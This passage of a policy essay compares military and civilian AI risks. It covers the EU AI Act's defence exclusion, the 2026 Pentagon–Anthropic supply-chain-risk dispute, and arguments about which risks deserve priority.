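The five-year horizon suits a sudden cyberattack better than a loss of skill or influence that may take a generation. The weapons category is also broad, covering a state's autonomous weapons, a criminal's malware and a biological weapon built with help from AI. The 21% is therefore not an estimate for military AI, and a government could not use it to compare spending on arms control with spending on civilian oversight.

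### What the law leaves out on each side

The EU's AI Act covers many civilian systems, but Article 2(3) excludes those sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies to private contractors as well as armies. *Recital 24* of the preamble, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that defence is subject to public international law, which EU lawmakers considered the more appropriate framework.

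The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army and a city police force use the same face-recognition program, the Act exempts the army's use but not ordinary police use. It is harder to define the limits of national security because, as an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out, it is difficult to separate from public security. A government that wanted to watch protesters could exploit this by calling them a threat to the nation.

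Article 14's rule on automation bias would have suited the Patriot crews, but because of the exclusion it does not cover air defence systems. The laws of war contain no equally specific rule.

The autonomous weapons instrument that CCW states agreed to draft in November 2026 would not cover Robodebt, a doctor's loss of skill, a market crash or taxis blocking a road, even if it became a complete ban. National laws cover each of these separately, but no such law covers gradual disempowerment, because every step may be legal and no regulator is responsible for the combined effect. The UN's scientific panel can study such civilian risks but cannot make rules.

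Human rights law can apply to uses near the border between peacetime and military use. Giovanardi describes a case from July 2023 in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a man's rights to privacy and free expression. The authorities had used face recognition against him after he demonstrated in the Moscow underground. But a ruling like this comes after the harm and depends on somebody bringing a case.

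### Technology that moves between civilian and military use

Giovanardi writes that civilian and military AI differ in who funds and supervises them. Companies and universities develop civilian AI, often with venture capital, and answer to industry and consumer regulators. Governments fund military AI from defence budgets and keep much of the work secret. He also warns that the distinction is hard to maintain, since each side uses the other's inventions and rules for one can hinder the other.

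Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) described expertise moving from military to commercial organisations. Driverless cars help to explain this shift, because the companies working on them were solving a harder navigation problem than most military drones posed. A drone can follow a map through mostly empty air, while a car has to predict what every nearby driver, cyclist and pedestrian will do. The paper warned that armed forces without enough experts of their own might end up with unsafe systems.

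It also argued that a ban on military use may be impractical if equal or better technology is available commercially. Commercial availability does not rule out a ban, since states have prohibited chemical weapons even though industry needs many of the same chemicals. But software would be harder to inspect, because an army could turn a permitted drone into a prohibited weapon with an update.

In 2026 this movement of technology led to a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic had signed a US$200 million contract with the department in July 2025. That September the department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans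 and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. Contractors may no longer use Claude in their work for the department, though other parts of the federal government still can. The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

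In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority, which found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised. The majority considered the company's motive irrelevant. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Henderson disagreed because, in her view, the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

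Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

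The department is partly concerned about dependence. An army that builds its planning around a commercial model has a problem if the supplier blocks a function during a war, and voters choose governments, not companies, to decide how to fight. Anthropic replies that it accepts the military's authority over operational decisions, and that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Patriot shootings show that misidentification can be deadly, but they don't show how reliable today's models are because they involved a much older system.

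A supplier's restrictions are also a weak substitute for law, because another supplier may agree to do the work and a company can change its own policy. The two uses in dispute pose different kinds of risk. Autonomous weapons concern the conduct of war, while mass surveillance of a country's own people resembles the peacetime profiling that Surber feared. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover this surveillance, even if the same model could be used for both.

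### Which risks deserve priority?

People who would put weapons first argue that weapons are meant to kill and that deaths are irreversible. A mistaken exchange of fire between two well-armed states could kill more people in a day than all the civilian cases combined. States may also find it easier to agree on limits before such weapons become common, which is a reason to act soon. The experts' concerns partly support this view. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the top three concerns for 26.8% of experts, more than any other risk, but power centralisation was close behind at 23.5%.

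This argument is strongest for weapons that search for human targets. It is weaker for systems that mainly intercept incoming missiles, such as Patriot, which probably protected people in 2003. The worst outcomes are also projections, since no known mistake by an autonomous weapon has started a war and no market crash or stalled taxi fleet has yet brought down a society.

The argument for putting civilian risks first is that they affect many people and get little attention. Robodebt alone affected far more people than the Patriot shootings. Yet in the MIT database of AI risks, far more documents mention weapons and cyberattacks than overreliance or multi-agent risk.

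Harm to a very large group can also go unnoticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon has a 1% chance each year of starting a clash that kills 100,000 people. Suppose also that a fault in medical software raises the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for 100 million patients. Each would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The clash would be widely known, but the software's victims would die in different hospitals, among many patients who would have died anyway, so perhaps nobody would connect the deaths.

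But harm that nobody has noticed is also unproven. The colonoscopy studies have not settled whether doctors lose skill, and gradual disempowerment is still an argument about the future. The best evidence of harm from civilian use comes from cases where investigators have documented the damage, such as Robodebt. The number of people exposed is a poor guide to severity by itself, because a death is worse than a false debt.

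Even a perfect ranking by severity would not be enough to decide where to spend money. That also depends on what each risk would cost to reduce and which measures would work, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask. A government might reasonably spend money on a smaller risk that it could mostly remove rather than on a larger one that it had no means of reducing.

Controlling autonomous weapons and regulating civilian systems also compete less than participants in the debate suggest, because diplomats in Geneva negotiate arms treaties while domestic bodies such as health ministries and benefits auditors oversee civilian systems. The two efforts compete mainly for technical experts, research money and ministers' time. Work on weapons has the better claim to these where an error could start a war before anyone could intervene, because a later correction could not reverse the deaths.

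In other areas, documented civilian harm is the better place to start. A government can change its own welfare rules or require emergency exercises for robotaxis without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree. Research on human oversight could help in both civilian and military settings, since a soldier with a minute to decide and an official with many files to review both need information from outside the system they are checking.
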